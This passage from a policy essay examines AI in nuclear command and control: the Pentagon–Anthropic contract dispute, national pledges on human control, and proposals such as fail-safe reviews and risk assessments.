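The Pentagon also wants to connect more of its software. Hays writes that NC3 modernisation must fit with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces and with allies. Kimball fears that a cyber attack on a conventional network could then look like an attack on nuclear command, and that badly configured conventional software could affect nuclear weapons. Separate networks would reduce both dangers, but complete separation would make it slower for a president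 to compare conventional and nuclear options.

### A supplier joins the bargaining

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that a supplier can become a player in what Allison called bureaucratic politics. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was the first commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" clauses in its AI contracts.

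Part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a hypothetical nuclear attack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop missiles flying towards the United States. A defence official said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon could call the company. Anthropic disputes this, according to the NBC News report *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) places it in January.

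Whatever was said, the example explains the Pentagon's concern. A procedure that requires a telephone call to a supplier can't work reliably when a decision must be made in ten minutes. Officials told Axios that they could not negotiate over individual uses before or after an operation. Michael also said he had been shocked to discover how much the department relied on one company (Fortune, 2026).

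Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, and it refused the day before. Officials had threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain wider authority over its products. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove them within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

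Removing Claude also meant changing routines. Users in the department told Capacity that the removal could take up to 18 months, three times as long as the order allowed, because they would have to rebuild connections to other software, retrain tools and recertify the systems. Some parts of the forces moved quickly. In March, a Marine Corps colonel said his service would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

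Each side has so far won one case. Anthropic brought two cases because the government had relied on two legal powers. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. He based this forecast on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that ruled for the government.

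The political argument is about who should limit the use of force. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to a supplier having a "private veto" over lawful operations. Officials, unlike companies, answer to elected leaders. But a company must decide what it is willing to sell, and requiring only that uses be lawful is a weak limit where the law has not caught up with the technology. Having more suppliers reduces the power of each one, though the Pentagon's agreements with seven companies don't remove the cost of switching.

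Most importantly for crisis advice, the two sides in the dispute did not argue about intelligence analysis or operational planning, to which Anthropic had no objection in principle. An AI advisor that leaves the decision to a person is also not an autonomous weapon. The contract terms therefore limit force and surveillance but leave advice largely open.

Replacing one model with another can also change the advice. Some models in the CSIS and Scale AI benchmark recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use far more often than others. A ministry that switched suppliers for contractual reasons could acquire a more aggressive advisor without anyone deciding to change its policy. Repeating the old model's tests on the new one would reveal this, but a short deadline for removing the old model leaves less time for testing.

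### What the pledges cover

Seven nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Some of their texts cover only the decision to use a weapon, while others also cover the work that informs it, a difference that matters for an AI advisor.

| Text | What people must control | Does it reach earlier advice? |
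|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Nuclear weapons, through "human political control" | Not explicitly |
| Joint US, British and French paper, August 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if the advice is "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US Congress, Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Actions that carry out the President's decisions | Not explicitly |
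| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with people bearing ultimate responsibility | Not explicitly |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |
| Russian report, 2026 | The field of nuclear weapons, where human judgement must be "decisive" | Unclear |
| US report, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the President's decisions | Yes, in general terms |

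Pakistan has said that it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its strategy, Britain promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it does not rule out such use.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was important because China and the United States made it together. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment in War on the Rocks, call it a valuable first step. It would rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but it would not affect a system that reports a probable attack to either president and ranks three responses, since the president would still decide.

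The American policy goes further by including the actions that inform the President, but an organisation could comply with it in very different ways. An analyst could read fifty reports and check an LLM's summary against them, or read only the summary and press "send". Both approaches have a human in the loop, as did the mistaken report about the Chinese ship.

The Arms Control Association traces "in the loop" to a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. This is reasonably clear for a missile launcher, but an intelligence summary doesn't select or fire at targets. Applying the phrase to advice requires a further rule about what the person must see and how long they must have to check it.

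Recent instructions don't include that rule. President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. That directive may not apply to software that only summarises reports, because it is about weapons.

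International texts have similar gaps. In 2023 the State Department's draft declaration on responsible military AI included human control over nuclear decisions, but Kimball notes that the current version omits this provision. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies under which AI in NC3 stays subject to human oversight and cannot start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. Russia has objected to including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. The lack of a definition is a fair objection, but the nuclear powers could negotiate one. The Arms Control Association finds no active talks among them on how to apply the principle.

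### The case for wider use

Supporters of AI advice point to how little time and help a president has now. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision-support tool could help the president compare the military effects and civilian harm of several tailored options. In the few minutes after a nuclear warning, the tool might help him choose better than he could from the black book. He might still choose less well than he would with experienced advisers and several days to think, but he wouldn't have those in that situation.

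Bendor and Hammond recommended this kind of comparison, and the black book could be improved. If a tool could accurately estimate, within ten seconds, how many people an option would kill, it would give a president information that the present routine may not supply in time.

However, calculating harm quickly is a narrower task than advising on whether to strike. Planners can compare a casualty model with other casualty models before a crisis, but they have no similar test for whether an adversary will stop after a limited strike. A tool that shows both answers on one screen might make the prediction about the adversary seem as accurate as the casualty estimate. The survey that Slovic and Lin describe also suggests that knowing the casualties may not be enough.

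Better warning is the other main benefit. AI could process more satellite, radar and intelligence data and so give leaders more time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. The procedures that follow a warning determine whether leaders get that time. In November 1979, officers took almost six minutes to judge the attack warning false. If AI had cut this to two minutes, a president facing a real attack could have had four more minutes to think, or planners could have moved his deadline four minutes earlier.

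Speed can also remove a useful delay. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that slow human channels, such as diplomatic messages, give both sides a chance to hold back. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, by contrast, treats AI adoption as a race. These views apply to different steps, since it is nearly always good to detect a false alarm faster but may not be good to choose a response faster.

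AI warning could even shorten an adversary's decision time. If one state uses AI to find missile launchers that used to be hidden, the other may fear losing them and plan to fire sooner. The first state would then have better information but face a more dangerous opponent. This objection would apply less to AI that predicts when a radar needs repair. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities in planning, predictive maintenance and measures to keep nuclear weapons safe and secure, while giving priority to avoiding catastrophic risks and preserving human judgement.

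### Which routines the proposals would protect

Several proposals are meant to turn the general pledges into working rules. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that human authority over launches will mean little unless cooperative security agreements turn the principle into operational safeguards. In his speech, Kimball proposes safeguards such as keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch systems and banning AI from selecting nuclear targets, including new targets chosen during a war.

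Physically disconnecting warning systems from launch systems would prevent a warning system from sending a launch order, and a state could confirm the separation by inspecting its own cables and software. This would do little to protect the assessment of warnings, because a person can still pass a false warning to the President. The step it does protect, the execution of a launch order, already requires people in the United States to authenticate the order and turn keys.

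The targeting ban would prevent a flawed model from drafting the options a leader chooses from, but it would have greater drawbacks. It would rule out the new, possibly smaller options that supporters hope AI will produce. The ban would also need to define AI, since planning staffs already use software to match weapons with targets. A narrower rule could let AI calculate the consequences of options that people had drafted, but forbid it to add or rank options.

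Agreements between states would be harder to enforce than domestic rules, because satellites that can count missile silos can't detect whether a Russian planner used an LLM. Kimball proposes that nuclear states regularly report to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in NC3 and what they do to reduce the risks. These reports could be incomplete or false, but they would still give officials a reason to find out what their own forces use, and a rival that knew a particular warning was AI-assisted might interpret a strange alert more cautiously.

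In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, calls on every nuclear state to carry out periodic, independent reviews of how its systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the paper, thinks AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

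A fail-safe review would mainly protect detection and assessment, and it could help the organisation learn. It examines the whole procedure, so a reviewer before June 1980 might have asked why NORAD tested its communications with a message in the same format as an attack warning. A test of the chip alone would not have raised that question. To check how AI is used, reviewers could follow one intelligence report from the sensor to the briefing and note each place where a model summarised it.

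Periodic reviews may come too rarely, though, because a supplier can update a model several times a year and a staff can change its standard prompt in an afternoon. Reviews would work better with triggers of the kind Assaad and Williams propose, such as a new model, a new data source or a use that the last review had not considered. Independent review is also difficult, because outsiders need access to some of a state's most secret procedures, and the officials who grant that access may also have approved the system.

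The risk assessment framework proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' memo comes closest to protecting information filtering. It would measure how often a model invents facts when given the kind of material nuclear staff would give it. It would also include simulated attacks that try to corrupt the model's data or hijack the model. Finally, it would test the model together with its operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, which most existing experiments on AI advice have not done.

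The memo would assign the assessments to STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Both have the relevant knowledge, but STRATCOM wants the technology, and the digital office is responsible for both spreading AI through the department and testing it. An official who found a serious fault might have to report it to a superior who had already promised the system to Congress. Giving the final test to an office that gains nothing from adoption would reduce this conflict of interest.

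The memo also proposes that the digital office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials approve requirements and trade-offs for the nuclear arsenal. In Allison's terms, this would put people who understand AI into the action channel before the important choices are made. It would help with a problem the roundtable identified, which is that policymakers often don't know what current models can do and developers often don't know how nuclear operations work. But the new members could not veto the council's decisions, and they might argue for faster adoption.

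These proposals leave a gap. Firebreaks apply to launch and targeting, while the reviews and tests apply to nuclear systems that officials already know contain AI. A summary that an LLM wrote in a conventional headquarters could reach the President without being covered by any of them. One remedy would be an SOP requiring every AI-assisted finding to keep a label, a link to its original sources and the name of the person who checked those sources, wherever it is sent. If time allowed, an officer at the conference could then ask that person what the summary had left out.
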